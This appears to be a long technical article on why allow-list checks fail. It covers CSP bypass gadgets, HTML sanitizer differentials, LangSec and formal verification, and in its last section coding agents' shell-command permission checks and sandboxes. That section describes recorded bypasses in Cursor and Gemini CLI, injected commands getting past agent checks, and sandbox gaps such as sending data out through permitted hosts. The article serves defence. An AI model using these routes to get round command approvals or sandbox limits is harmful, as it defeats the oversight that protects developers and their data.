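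A listed site could also host a library with gadgets in it, such as the framework AngularJS, which researchers found on 101,330 domains. Even if the shop doesn't use AngularJS, the attacker's markup can load a copy stored by the map service into the shop's page and supply the placeholders for it to evaluate. An error message that repeats part of a request can also be a problem if the browser can parse it as JavaScript.

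An old library or a working JSONP endpoint is not a fault in the site that hosts it, so the map service's operators have no reason to remove either one. They may not even know about the shop's policy.

Longer lists were much easier to defeat. The median policy listed 12 sites, and the researchers could defeat 94.8 percent of policies of that length. Removing the JSONP endpoints and copies of AngularJS from the ten worst sites would hardly have helped. The researchers could defeat 68 percent of all policies using only those ten sites, but they could also defeat 66 percent using only the others.

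CSP lets the shop list one file on the map service instead of the whole site, but browsers ignore the file's path if the request arrives through a redirect, because checking it could reveal private information about where the redirect led. Many sites have an address that forwards visitors to any destination named in the request. If the list allows one of these addresses, an attacker can use it to load any file on the map service.

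Roth, Backes and Stock (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of Script Gadgets on CSP at Scale*, tested how often an attack that combines a listed site with a gadget library works in practice. They visited the 10,000 most popular sites and found 248 with a sound policy. For 29 of these, a listed site seemed to host AngularJS. A simulated injection worked on 24 of the 29, or about 10 percent of the sound policies, and failed on the other five because the file was only one module of the library. Weichselbaum and colleagues didn't run such a test, so they probably counted some harmless files. Those files can't have changed their result for strict policies by much, because JSONP alone accounted for 968 of the 1,015 strict policies with an unsafe list.

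One of the 24 belonged to Snapchat, whose policy listed only its own site and four Google addresses, one of which also served a copy of AngularJS. Because few sites can manage with such a short list, Roth, Backes and Stock generated a policy for each of the top 10,000 sites from the scripts that site loaded. They estimated that the same attack would work on about a third of the sites.

### Expired and mistyped domains

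A list can also become unsafe without any change to the list or to the code on a trusted site. Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Security Policy?*, used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. They found 373 that listed outside domains for scripts. Fifty of these, or 13 percent, listed at least one domain that an outsider could have abused:

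- Fifteen sites listed domains that had expired or that nobody had registered. Anyone could have bought the name and served scripts from it.
- Eleven sites listed a domain with an apparent typing error in it. Experian's policy contained one for seven months.
- Twenty-six sites, including Dropbox, listed domains that led to an address on a private network. Somebody on the same local network as the visitor, for example in a café, could have answered in the domain's place.

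(Some sites had more than one of these problems.)

Keeping a list correct took a lot of work even without such mistakes. Airbnb began testing a policy with 17 permitted sites in November 2014. Within months it was allowing scripts from any HTTPS address, and it changed the policy 222 times between May 2015 and December 2017 without closing that gap. It settled on a lasting list of 33 sites only in 2018. Many other sites gave up, and of 449 that tested a script policy in a mode that only reports violations, 130 went on to enforce one.

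### Nonces

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody could keep such a list secure for a complex application, and proposed approving individual scripts instead. Each time the server sends a page, it generates a random value, called a nonce, and puts it in the policy and on every script tag the shop's developers wrote. The browser runs only scripts with the right nonce. An attacker who inserts a script tag can't guess the nonce, and so can't load the JSONP endpoint or the old copy of AngularJS, whichever site they are on.

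Scripts often load further scripts, and most libraries don't support nonces, so the proposal included a keyword, `strict-dynamic`, that extends approval to any script an approved script adds to the page in the normal way. When this keyword is set, the browser ignores the list of sites.

Google first used a list of trusted addresses for its web application Google Maps Activities. The list needed five major changes in 2015 and grew to 15 long addresses, at least one of them a JSONP endpoint. After switching to nonces with `strict-dynamic`, the developers did not need to change the policy again before the paper appeared.

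Google's later results are encouraging. XSS fell from 30 percent of its payments to outside bug hunters in 2018 to 4.1 percent in 2023, according to Report URI's *Google chose CSP*. Report URI sells a service for monitoring these policies, so it benefits when sites adopt them. The share also depends on what Google paid for other bugs, and nonces can't explain the whole drop because Google introduced another defence, Trusted Types, in the same period.

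### Why gadgets survived nonces

A nonce stops an attacker from adding a script, but a gadget is in a script that the developer has approved. The help-text script in the shop's page would carry a valid nonce. Lekies and colleagues tested their 16 libraries against four kinds of policy:

| Policy | Libraries with a gadget that defeated it |
|---|---|
| List of script addresses, none with a known flaw | 3 |
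| Nonces only | 4 |
| Policy that also lets text run as code (`unsafe-eval`) | 10 |
| Nonces with `strict-dynamic` | 13 |

Nonces alone blocked most gadgets, which work by creating a new script or making the browser run text as code. The exceptions were in frameworks with their own placeholder interpreters. These can call functions on the page directly, so there is no new script for the browser to check. In one library, a placeholder could also read the page's nonce and copy it onto a new script.

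`strict-dynamic`, the keyword that made nonces practical, also made most gadgets useful to attackers again. Many libraries contain code that creates script elements, and under `strict-dynamic` the browser allows any script this code creates, including one the library took from an attacker's markup. Two of the 13 also needed `unsafe-eval`. In the crawl, 73.03 percent of domains had a data flow that might defeat `strict-dynamic`, though the researchers did not confirm each one with a working test.

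Trusted Types puts the check closer to the harmful effect. A site that turns it on makes the browser reject plain text in functions such as innerHTML and accept only values that have gone through code the developers set up for the purpose. The shop's help-text script would then stop working until somebody made it safe. According to Report URI, Google says that more than 130 services using Trusted Types have had no XSS arising in a page's own JavaScript. A framework that evaluates placeholders without using those functions would probably still be a problem.

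### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

In 2016, Weichselbaum and colleagues found a nonce in fewer than 1 percent of the script policies they collected. The HTTP Archive, which surveys millions of sites every year, reported nonces in about 20 percent of script policies and `strict-dynamic` in about 10 percent in its 2025 *Web Almanac*. The share of sites with any CSP rose from 18.5 to 21.9 percent in a year. But 92 percent of script policies still contained `unsafe-inline`. Browsers ignore that keyword when a nonce is present, and many developers keep it only for old browsers. Even if every policy with a nonce also had the keyword, roughly 70 percent of script policies would still allow inline scripts.

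Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* reports a crawl of the million most popular sites on 13 June 2026. Of 170,057 policies, 24.7 percent had a nonce, 1.6 percent had `strict-dynamic` and 46.8 percent had `unsafe-inline`. This count includes policies that don't deal with scripts, which partly explains the lower figure for `unsafe-inline`. Only 318 policies required Trusted Types, but its share of page views is much larger because large sites use it.

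Nonces spread slowly partly because they work only on script tags, not on the event handlers that pages also contain. An experiment by Steffens and colleagues, which *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) partly repeats, found that 86 percent of sites needed `unsafe-inline` because their JavaScript added such handlers to the page.

### What an entry on a list admits

An allow-list limits which items an attacker can use, but it permits everything those items can do in the place where they are used. It therefore contains the attacker only if every effect that a listed item can have there is one the defender means to allow. Even a careful check that an item is on the list does not establish this.

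*E(x)* also changes over time. A `data-help` attribute has no effect on a page until a developer adds a script that reads it. An entry for the map service permits more once the service uploads a library, and an entry for an expired domain permits whatever the next owner hosts there. In each case the list stays the same and the checker still works correctly. Nonces helped because allowing one script usually permits much less than allowing a whole site, but a script that contains an interpreter can still do a great deal.

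Cornelissen and Balliu describe a similar attack outside web pages, on programs in Java, PHP and C# that rebuild objects from stored data. The attacker supplies only data, but the data selects which of the program's own classes to use, and one of them may be able to start another program. An AI agent's list of network destinations can have the same weakness. If the shop lets its agent connect to a file-storage service to fetch product photos, and the rule names only the service, the agent can also upload customer records to a stranger's account there.

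## Can the checker be made to read input exactly as the interpreter does?

A sanitizer and a browser can't disagree about a piece of HTML if only one of them parses it. Browsers have begun to offer a function that works this way, but it doesn't help a server, which has to send text. If the checker and the interpreter must be separate programs, a computer can compare their parsers only when the input language is simple enough. For richer languages, somebody has to write a proof about the particular parsers.

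### Six steps and two parses

When a web page cleans a review with DOMPurify, it usually passes the result to innerHTML. Braun, in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, breaks this into six steps. (Braun works on web security at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and helped to design the replacement.)

1. DOMPurify takes the review as a string of text, with an optional list of allowed elements.
2. It parses the string into a tree, without knowing where in the page the review will go.
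3. It removes the elements that its settings don't allow.
4. It writes the remaining tree out as text.
5. The browser parses that text again, this time as the content of a particular element in the page.
6. The browser inserts the second tree into the page.

Steps 2 and 5 can produce different trees even though the same browser does both. One reason is that writing a tree out and parsing it again doesn't always return the original, as with nested forms. The other is that the browser parses the same string differently depending on the element around it. For example, it turns `<td>Kettle</td>` into a table cell inside a table row, but inside a `div` it ignores the tags and keeps only the word. DOMPurify receives only a string, so it has to guess the context, as Jack J points out in *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API*.

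### setHTML

The browser's own Sanitizer API replaces all six steps with one call, made on the element that will hold the review:

```
reviewBox.setHTML(reviewText)
```

The browser then parses the text as the content of `reviewBox`, removes whatever the allow-list doesn't permit, and puts the cleaned tree into the page. In the sanitizer notation above, the visitor gets the cleaned tree *t* itself, whereas older designs delivered *P(S(t))*, which could differ from *t*.

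Unlike most sanitizers, the method returns nothing, so a developer has no output to misuse. Braun had first planned a function that took a string and returned a clean one, but the page would have had to parse that string again. Telling the function about the context would have fixed only part of the problem, because a developer could still have used the result in a different context.

Jack J's article shows that a determined developer can still get around this by reading the cleaned content back out of the element as text and inserting it somewhere else.

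Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026, was the first browser to ship the standardised Sanitizer API, as Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* announced. Chrome had shipped an early version years before and withdrawn it. Jack J's support table lists the API in Chrome and Edge from version 146, although Web Platform DX's compatibility page, *Sanitizer API*, still showed neither in June. Safari doesn't support it, so a site with Safari visitors has to keep DOMPurify as a fallback. *Intent to ship* (Schuster and Braun, 2025) reported that engineers from all three browser engines had engaged with the specification. According to *setHTML(), Trusted Types and the Sanitizer API*, the Safari team had a positive position on the API but had not started to implement it. In December 2026, MDN's *HTML Sanitizer API* still marked the feature "Limited availability".

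### Closing the old routes

setHTML protects a page only where its developers call it. A large site may have thousands of lines that still use innerHTML, and one forgotten line is enough for an attack. Trusted Types, which makes the browser refuse plain strings in such places, deals with this problem.

Kotowicz, in *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types*, describes the attack as a flow from a source to a sink. A source is anything an outsider controls, such as a username or part of a web address. A sink is a function that can run code, such as innerHTML. Finding every flow in a large program is difficult, but the browser can identify every sink. W3C's *Trusted Types* (2024) therefore makes sinks accept only "non-spoofable, typed values in place of strings". For HTML the type is TrustedHTML. A script can create a TrustedHTML value only by calling a policy,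 a function the site's developers wrote to convert strings to that type. The site names the permitted policies in its Content Security Policy.

This reduces the code that a security reviewer has to read from the whole site to a few policies. But a policy can be wrong, and one that returns its input unchanged gives no protection at all. Braun thinks that writing and maintaining policies takes constant vigilance from people who know security, and wouldn't ask it of every web developer. In *Perfect types with `setHTML()`*, Braun recommends a setting that allows no policies:

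```
require-trusted-types-for 'script'; trusted-types 'none';
```

The first half makes the sinks accept only trusted values, and the second half forbids anyone to create them, so the old functions for parsing HTML from strings stop working. Developers can still use setHTML and a related function, parseHTML, which builds a separate document whose parts they can copy into the page. Jun Kokatsu proposed the idea before setHTML existed, relying on the React framework to insert content safely. For HTML that scripts insert, the combination comes close to what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation, because every remaining route includes the check.

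For now, the strict header rules out DOMPurify as a fallback in Safari, which enforces Trusted Types but has no setHTML. The header would block innerHTML there, and DOMPurify's output has to go through a sink such as innerHTML, so the page would have no way to insert a formatted review from a string.

### Why servers are left out

A server that builds the shop's pages has no `reviewBox` to put a tree in, so it has to send text, which the visitor's browser will parse again.

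The programmer Hong finds this ironic, because servers are arguably where most sanitizing of untrusted HTML happens. They receive the reviews, store them and send them out again. Hong would have liked a plain function from string to string, which would have made many server packages unnecessary. Server-side JavaScript still depends on libraries with their own HTML parsers, which may differ subtly from the browser's.

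Hong's function would only partly solve the problem. A server that ran a real browser's parser would avoid the crude misreadings that Klein and Johns measured, but the visitor's browser would still parse the text a second time, in a context the server might not know. Braun dropped the string version because of the second parse and the uncertain context.

The shop could also send each review as raw data and have a script in the page pass it to setHTML. The visitor's browser then checks the review with the right parser and in the right context. This works only in browsers that support setHTML and have scripts switched on. The shop would have to sanitize any copy of the review in an email newsletter separately.

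### A smaller input language

Servers can avoid much of the problem by accepting fewer kinds of input. This is the main advice of language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed in the early 2010s. In *Seventy Years of Parsing*, Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith summarise its central claim that vulnerabilities arise when the inputs a system allows differ from those its programmer expected. The remedy is to define valid input exactly, keep the definition as simple as the job permits, and reject everything else before any other code touches it. The same parser should serve for both checking and use, so that later code receives the parsed structure and never the original text.

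Another LangSec principle is that parsers should have no more computational power than they need. If the code that handles a stranger's input can perform arbitrary computation, carefully chosen input may make it compute what the stranger wants. Lucas and colleagues treat this limit on parsers as a case of least privilege.

A small example shows what can go wrong without these rules. Suppose the shop's refund tool accepts an amount written as a subtraction, so that `80-30` means the price of an 80-euro kettle less 30 euros for missing parts. A checker enforces a limit of 50 euros. It then passes the original text to the payment system, which works out the amount again. The two programs use slightly different grammars:

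```
Checker:          amount = number   or   amount "-" number
Payment system:   amount = number   or   number "-" amount
```

| Input | Checker's result | Payment system's result |
|---|---|---|
| `40` | 40 | 40 |
| `80-30` | 50 | 50 |
| `80-30-20` | 30 | 70 |

With two minus signs, as in 80 − 30 − 20, the checker groups from the left and gets (80 − 30) − 20 = 30. The payment system groups from the right and gets 80 − (30 − 20) = 70. The checker approves a refund of 30 euros, but the customer receives 70. Tests with ordinary refunds would not have revealed the difference.

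Either half of the LangSec advice would prevent this. The shop could accept only a plain number, which has no grouping to misread. It should also forbid leading zeros, because some programs read `010` as eight. Or the checker could pass on the number it computed, 30, instead of the original text.

For reviews, the shop could accept only paragraphs and bold type with strictly matched tags, and return anything else to the customer with an error message. Its own code would then write new HTML from the parsed review, encoding all the text. The browser still parses the result, but markup this simple needs no repair, so the browser builds the intended tree. A webmail service can't do the same, because it has to display whatever other people's software sends. A coding agent can't easily do without the shell either, and the shell's command language is far richer than a list of amounts.

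### When a computer can compare two parsers

If the checker and the interpreter have to be separate, it would be useful to have a program that takes both grammars and reports whether they match. Whether such a program can exist depends on how complicated the grammars are.

In this theory a language is a set of strings, such as all valid dates, and a grammar is a set of rules that generates them. The simplest useful class is the regular languages. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognise a regular language by reading the string once from left to right. A program can run the checker's machine and the interpreter's machine on the same input and record which pair of states they are in. If the checker's machine has *m* states and the interpreter's has *n*, there are at most *m* × *n* pairs, so the program can explore every pair that some input reaches. If one machine accepts and the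 other rejects in any of these pairs, the program has found a string on which they disagree; otherwise they agree on all strings of any length. With 10 and 12 states there are at most 120 pairs, and if the machines disagree at all, they disagree on some string of fewer than 120 characters.

Context-free grammars allow rules that refer to themselves, as the two refund grammars do, so they can describe brackets nested to any depth. A machine for such a language needs memory that can grow without limit, so the list of pairs is no longer finite. A program could still test both grammars on every string in order of length. It would eventually find any disagreement, but if the grammars agreed it would run forever. Theorists have proved that the equivalence of context-free grammars is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every pair and always finish.

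Lucas and colleagues collect the known results, and distinguish between accepting the same strings and building the same trees:

| Class of grammar | Typical use | Same strings? | Same trees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Dates, order numbers | Decidable | Decidable |
| Visibly pushdown | Strictly nested tags | Decidable | Decidable |
| LL(*k*) and LR(*k*) | Programming languages, parsed with limited look-ahead | Decidable | Decidable |
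| Context-free in general | Any nested structure, including ambiguous ones | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Parsing expression grammars | A newer notation with ordered choices | Undecidable | No single definition |

The last column matters more for security. The two refund grammars accept exactly the same strings, so comparing strings would have missed the difference between them, which comparing trees would have found. Comparing trees is possible for context-free grammars in general, even though comparing strings is not.

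That doesn't help with HTML. HTML parsers accept every string, so they can differ only in the trees they build, and the standard defines those trees through a long procedure full of repair rules rather than a context-free grammar. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always produce the same output. Real inputs have a maximum size, so in principle one could check them all, but Lucas and colleagues note that a table of the possibilities would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Testing millions of samples, as Klein and Johns did, can find differences but can't rule them out.

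Many common file formats are also too complicated for the convenient classes of grammar. A format often gives the length of a field before its content, so `3aaa` is valid and `2aaa` is not. Context-free grammars can't express this in general, and Android's package format failed at such a field. Researchers introduced a new class in 2017 to handle lengths without the full power of a programming language. Formats like PDF, which contain tables that give the positions of other parts of the file, need still more power.

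Writing an exact grammar is hard even for experts. The 2004 paper that introduced parsing expression grammars included a grammar for a toy language whose strings are some number of *a*'s, then the same number of *b*'s, then the same number of *c*'s. The grammar had a mistake that nobody noticed for nearly a decade.

### Proofs about one parser

Undecidability rules out a method that works for all pairs of parsers, but it may still be possible to prove that two particular parsers agree, or that one of them has a useful property. In formal verification, an engineer states the property as a theorem about the program, and a person or an AI model writes a proof. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Unlike a test, which checks only selected inputs, a proved theorem holds for every input within its scope.

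De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI model converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into the programming language Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for all data smaller than one gigabyte and at every compression level. This theorem has the same form as the condition *P(S(t))* = *t*, with compression corresponding to writing out and decompression to parsing. No one can prove that condition for HTML in general, because nested forms are a counterexample.

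The theorem covers only files that the compressor produced. An attacker might send a file that no compressor would write, and two decompressors that both satisfy the theorem could treat that file differently.

Until recently, proofs about existing software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of odd inputs. Each test has a small program that passes arbitrary data to a library and checks for a crash. The researchers turned these tests, which cover only the inputs tried, into theorems that no input crashes the library.

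According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that 239 of these test programs end normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their own code). The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parser in use for decades.

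These proofs are about the compiled program, not its source code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) instead translates source code into Lean before proving anything, so a user must also trust the translation and the compiler. Proofs about the compiled program don't require trust in either, but they do require a model of the machine. Anthropic's proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a simplified Linux and a program that does one thing at a time. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86.

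This is a large advance against memory bugs. It does much less about parser differentials, because a parser that never crashes can still build the wrong tree, for example by misinterpreting `noscript`. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. It also points out that earlier verified systems turned out to have bugs, despite extensive review.

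The checker and the interpreter will agree on every input if both provably follow a specification that fixes one result for each input, including invalid input. The same project included a step in this direction. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel matches the published standard for the format.

Usually, though, only the checker is new or small enough for such a proof, and the interpreter is whatever people already use. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python, along with a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both. The results matched for 99.95 percent of the programs and differed for roughly 850. All of these were known edge cases, but attackers look for such cases. A sanitizer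 proven to follow the HTML standard would have the same weakness wherever a browser departs from the standard, as Firefox did with drawings.

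## How do coding agents check shell commands, and what has gone wrong?

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and similar coding agents decide whether a command may run without a person's approval by comparing its text with a list of rules. Researchers have repeatedly found ways past these checks, and several vendors now tell users not to treat them as a security boundary. For containment, the vendors recommend a sandbox, which limits what a program can access while it runs, regardless of the command's text.

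A coding agent edits a software project's files, installs packages and runs tests. It does much of this through the shell, a program that reads a line of text and starts the programs named there. *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that one tool runs every terminal command in Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). A list of tool names could only permit all commands or none, so the checker has to look at the command itself.

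### From text to a running program

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks a coding agent how long the product descriptions are. The agent outputs this command:

```
wc -w *.txt
```

The program `wc` counts words when it receives the option `-w`, and `*.txt` stands for every text file in the folder. The shell replaces the pattern with the names of the files it finds, and then starts `wc` with a list of separate arguments:

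```
["wc", "-w", "kettles.txt", "toasters.txt"]
```

So `wc` never receives the asterisk. The shell also fills in variables, removes quotation marks, inserts the output of other commands and redirects results into files. Its input is a full programming language, with conditions and loops. The checker reads the line before any of this happens.

### How a command gets permission

A line can contain several commands, so the checker usually splits it first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a line without asking only if every command in it is allowed, and VS Code does the same by default. Otherwise, permission to run the shop's tests would also cover any command that followed on the same line.

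Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, splits a line only if it consists of plain words joined by a few simple operators. If the line contains a wildcard, a variable, a redirection or a loop, Codex treats the whole script as one item without interpreting it. A rule for `wc` would not cover the command above because it contains an asterisk. This restriction resembles the LangSec advice to keep the input language small.

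The checker then looks for a rule that matches each command. Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's *Policy engine* and OpenAI's *Rules* document four versions of this step. (Gemini CLI is Google's agent for the command line, and a regular expression is a notation for text patterns.)

| Product | What a rule matches | If several rules match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Text of a command, with `*` for any text | Refusing comes before asking, and asking before allowing |
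| VS Code | A command, or a regular expression | Asking comes before allowing |
| Gemini CLI | Start of the command text, or a regular expression | The rule with the highest priority number decides |
| Codex | List of arguments, starting with the first | The most restrictive rule decides |

Whoever writes a rule has to know the program well. In Claude Code, `Bash(git log *)` permits commands that show a project's history, with any options, while `Bash(git *)` permits everything the version-control program git can do, including publishing the code.

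Rules also miss commands, because most commands can be written in several ways. In OpenAI's example, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed change to a project, doesn't match if an option comes between those words, although the program does the same thing. If the rule allows the command, the user has to answer one unnecessary question, but if the rule forbids it, the command may run, which is the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in deny-lists. Anthropic says that a rule against a program covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile".

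Conflicts between rules have different results in different products. Claude Code never lets a narrow permission override a broad ban. Gemini CLI calculates a priority for each rule:

final priority = tier + (priority in the file / 1000)

Built-in rules are in tier 1, a user's own rules in tier 4 and an administrator's in tier 5. A user's rule with priority 10 scores 4.010, which outranks every built-in rule because those can't exceed 1.999. Within a tier, a carelessly written permission can override a carefully written ban if its priority number is higher.

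When no rule matches, the agent normally asks the user. Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, such as those that list or search files. It asks about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters. Gemini CLI asks before running shell commands by default, and refuses them if nobody is there to answer.

Anthropic designed several of Claude Code's finer rules so that it asks the user or refuses when in doubt. For example, if a file name is a link to another file, Claude Code applies a permission to read it only if both the link and the real file match the permission, but applies a ban if either one matches.

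When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a new rule for the project. Claude Code offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything the rule would permit. Even so, an allow-list can grow one approval at a time while the developer is trying to finish something else.

### Text that changes after the check

A checker can fail because the shell rewrites the text after the check, turning a permitted command into one that is not on the list. The same kind of parser differential defeated HTML sanitizers.

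MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) records an allow-list bypass that the AI code editor Cursor fixed in version 1.3. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a later one, CVE-2025-62354, in which a parsing flaw let unlisted commands run without confirmation until Cursor fixed it in version 2.0. Cursor's developers, like DOMPurify's, had fixed one case and left another of the same class.

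The later repair took about three months. In its reply to HiddenLayer, a security company, Cursor called the allow-list "best-effort, not a security boundary". It said a determined agent or a prompt injection might get around the list, and recommended the sandbox. Microsoft similarly calls automatic approval in VS Code's terminal "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". VS Code's parser may miss some of the commands in a line, and it parses commands for two other shells, zsh and fish, with a grammar written for bash.

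The problem is also common in open-source agents. *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026) surveyed eleven of them and found that ten could run harmful injected commands if the model complied and automatic execution was on. The eleventh, Continue, blocked them in its default editor mode because it normalized commands before checking them.

Normalizing a command means converting it to a standard form, so that the checker treats different spellings of it the same way. This brings the checker's interpretation of the command closer to the shell's. But part of a command may come from a variable or another program's output, and a checker that only reads text can't determine that part because the shell fills it in when it runs the line. The checker can still detect that something is missing and ask the user, as Continue does when it finds a variable.

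### Commands that depend on earlier steps

Even if the checker and the shell parse a line as the same command, the command's effect can depend on what happened earlier. For example, a rule might allow `npm test`, which runs the tests defined in a project's files. The agent can usually edit those files, so the same allowed command may do something different after an edit. Entries for trusted sites in a Content Security Policy had the same weakness.

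Environment variables are another example. These are named settings that a program inherits from the shell, such as the list of folders to search for other programs. Changing one can alter what a trusted command does later, even though the command's text stays the same.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), some built-in shell commands could change these variables in Cursor without being on the allow-list or needing approval, until Cursor fixed this in version 2.3. HiddenLayer lists a related advisory from September 2026 about Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, whose check ignored environment settings placed before a permitted command.

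In some of these cases, Claude Code asks the user for approval. It does this before a command changes certain important variables, even if the rest of the command only reads files. It also does this when a command moves to another folder and then starts git there, because a folder can contain scripts that git runs automatically. Somebody has to notice each such dependency before a precaution can be added. To eliminate the problem, a checker for single commands would have to track every earlier step and account for their effects on every program they could influence.

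### Rules that were not enforced

A correct decision about a command has no effect unless the program that runs the command enforces it. Products with several operating modes are prone to this failure, because a rule may apply in one mode but not in another.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) reports that when Gemini CLI ran unattended on a build server, a hostile configuration file in a project could make it run code on the host computer before the sandbox started. Google fixed this in version 0.39.1. Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* reports a separate fault covered by the same advisory. In the mode that approves all tools automatically, earlier versions ignored the detailed list of permitted commands, so an entry for one harmless command permitted any command.

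Both faults broke the principle of complete mediation. Code ran before the sandbox existed, so the sandbox could not limit it. The program also didn't check the allow-list, which may itself have been sensible. Google's update also stopped unattended runs from trusting a project folder automatically, so somebody now has to declare the folder trusted before Gemini CLI loads the folder's settings.

A Cursor user found a similar gap and reported it in the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*. The reply confirmed that Cursor didn't apply the list in that mode because the sandbox was meant to replace it, and acknowledged that the settings page was confusing. Cursor has since reorganised these modes. VS Code still has an exception that users might not expect. In sessions that use Microsoft's Copilot agent, the software may approve a read-only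 or sandboxed command before it evaluates the user's rules, so a rule that requires the user's approval has no effect in those cases.

A check can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. For example, somebody might change a link after the check so that a file name that led to a permitted file now leads to a different one. Claude Code's file tools therefore confirm, when they open a file, that its name still leads to the approved location.

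### Starting programs without a shell

If the shell's rewriting causes trouble, an agent could avoid the shell. The tool would take a program's name and a list of separate arguments, and the operating system would start the program with exactly that list:

```
["git", "commit", "-m", "Correct the price of the kettle"]
```

Here the last item is a message that git stores with the change, and no program interprets any of its characters as further commands. Parameterised queries protect databases in much the same way. The checker and the operating system also use the same list, so they cannot parse the command differently.

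Codex's rules compare lists of this kind, but the agent often sends a whole script for the shell to run, so Codex has to split simple scripts into separate commands. Scripts are useful to agents, as they are to programmers, because one line can search a thousand files, sort the results and save them. Without a shell, the same work would take several tool calls and some way of passing data between them.

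A vendor can also provide a separate tool for a common job, with rules suited to it. Claude Code has one for fetching web pages, and a rule such as `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` names the permitted host. The checker then only has to compare host names, rather than find an address in a line of shell code. But Anthropic points out that such a rule alone doesn't restrict network access if the agent can still run a download program in the shell.

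Argument lists also don't undo the effects of earlier steps. A program started without a shell still inherits environment variables and reads the project's files, which earlier steps may have changed. Some programs exist to start other programs, so a rule that allows one of these with any arguments can let the agent run many others.

### How a sandbox works

To write to a disk or open a network connection, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox gives the kernel limits in advance, and the kernel applies them to every such request. Anthropic documents how this works for shell commands in Claude Code. On Linux, the process is roughly as follows.

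1. Claude Code translates the user's settings into limits on which folders a command may change, which files it may not read and which hosts it may contact.
2. It starts the command inside those limits with a program called bubblewrap. Every process the command starts is subject to the same limits, so a test program can't escape them by launching another program.
3. When a process tries to change a file, the kernel permits this only in the allowed folders. By default these are the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added.
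4. The process has no network connection of its own. It can reach only a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections, and the proxy compares the name of each requested host with an allow-list.
5. If the kernel or the proxy refuses a request, that operation fails and the model receives the error as part of the command's result.

On macOS, a system feature called Seatbelt does the work of bubblewrap.

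None of these steps depends on interpreting the command's text. If the shell turns a harmless-looking line into a harmful command, the resulting program can't change files in the developer's other folders. If an altered variable makes a trusted command start the wrong program, the same limits apply to it. Anthropic writes that the boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run". This comes much closer to containment than a list of commands does, because the developer can state the permitted effects directly.

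A sandbox also uses allow-lists, but of folders and hosts, which the kernel and the proxy can check when the agent tries to access them. With an allow-list of commands, somebody has to predict each command's effects from its name.

The limits on file access and network access depend on each other. A misled agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system's configuration to give itself a network connection.

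Vendors have chosen different defaults. The table below draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and an announcement by Zed, which also makes a code editor.

| Product | Sandbox by default | Where commands can write | Hosts they can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Project and temporary folders | None until someone approves them |
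| Codex on a developer's computer | Yes | Project and temporary folders | None |
| Cursor | Yes, where the command can run in it | Project and temporary folders | A built-in list of nearly 100 entries |
| Zed | Yes | Project folders, except git's data | None |

VS Code's sandbox was still a preview in November 2026, and experimental on Windows.

All these products also have to protect some files inside the project. A sandboxed command might otherwise edit a settings file, a startup script or a git script that another program later reads or runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to a fixed list of such files, mainly in the project folder and Claude Code's settings folder. A user can exempt one of them only by switching off all the limits on files. The list covers shell startup scripts only in the project folder, so a user who lets commands write to other folders may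 expose the scripts there. Codex makes git's data and its own settings folder read-only, and Cursor has a list comparable to Claude Code's.

### What a sandbox leaves open

The most obvious gap is that data can leave through a permitted site. Anthropic warns about this for broad entries such as `github.com`, where anyone can have an account. Cursor's built-in list includes `github.com` and several storage services. Claude Code's proxy normally doesn't read encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish downloads from uploads. It also relies on the host name that the program supplies, and Anthropic says a program may be able to exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list. An organisation that needs a stronger limit has to install its own proxy that inspects the traffic.

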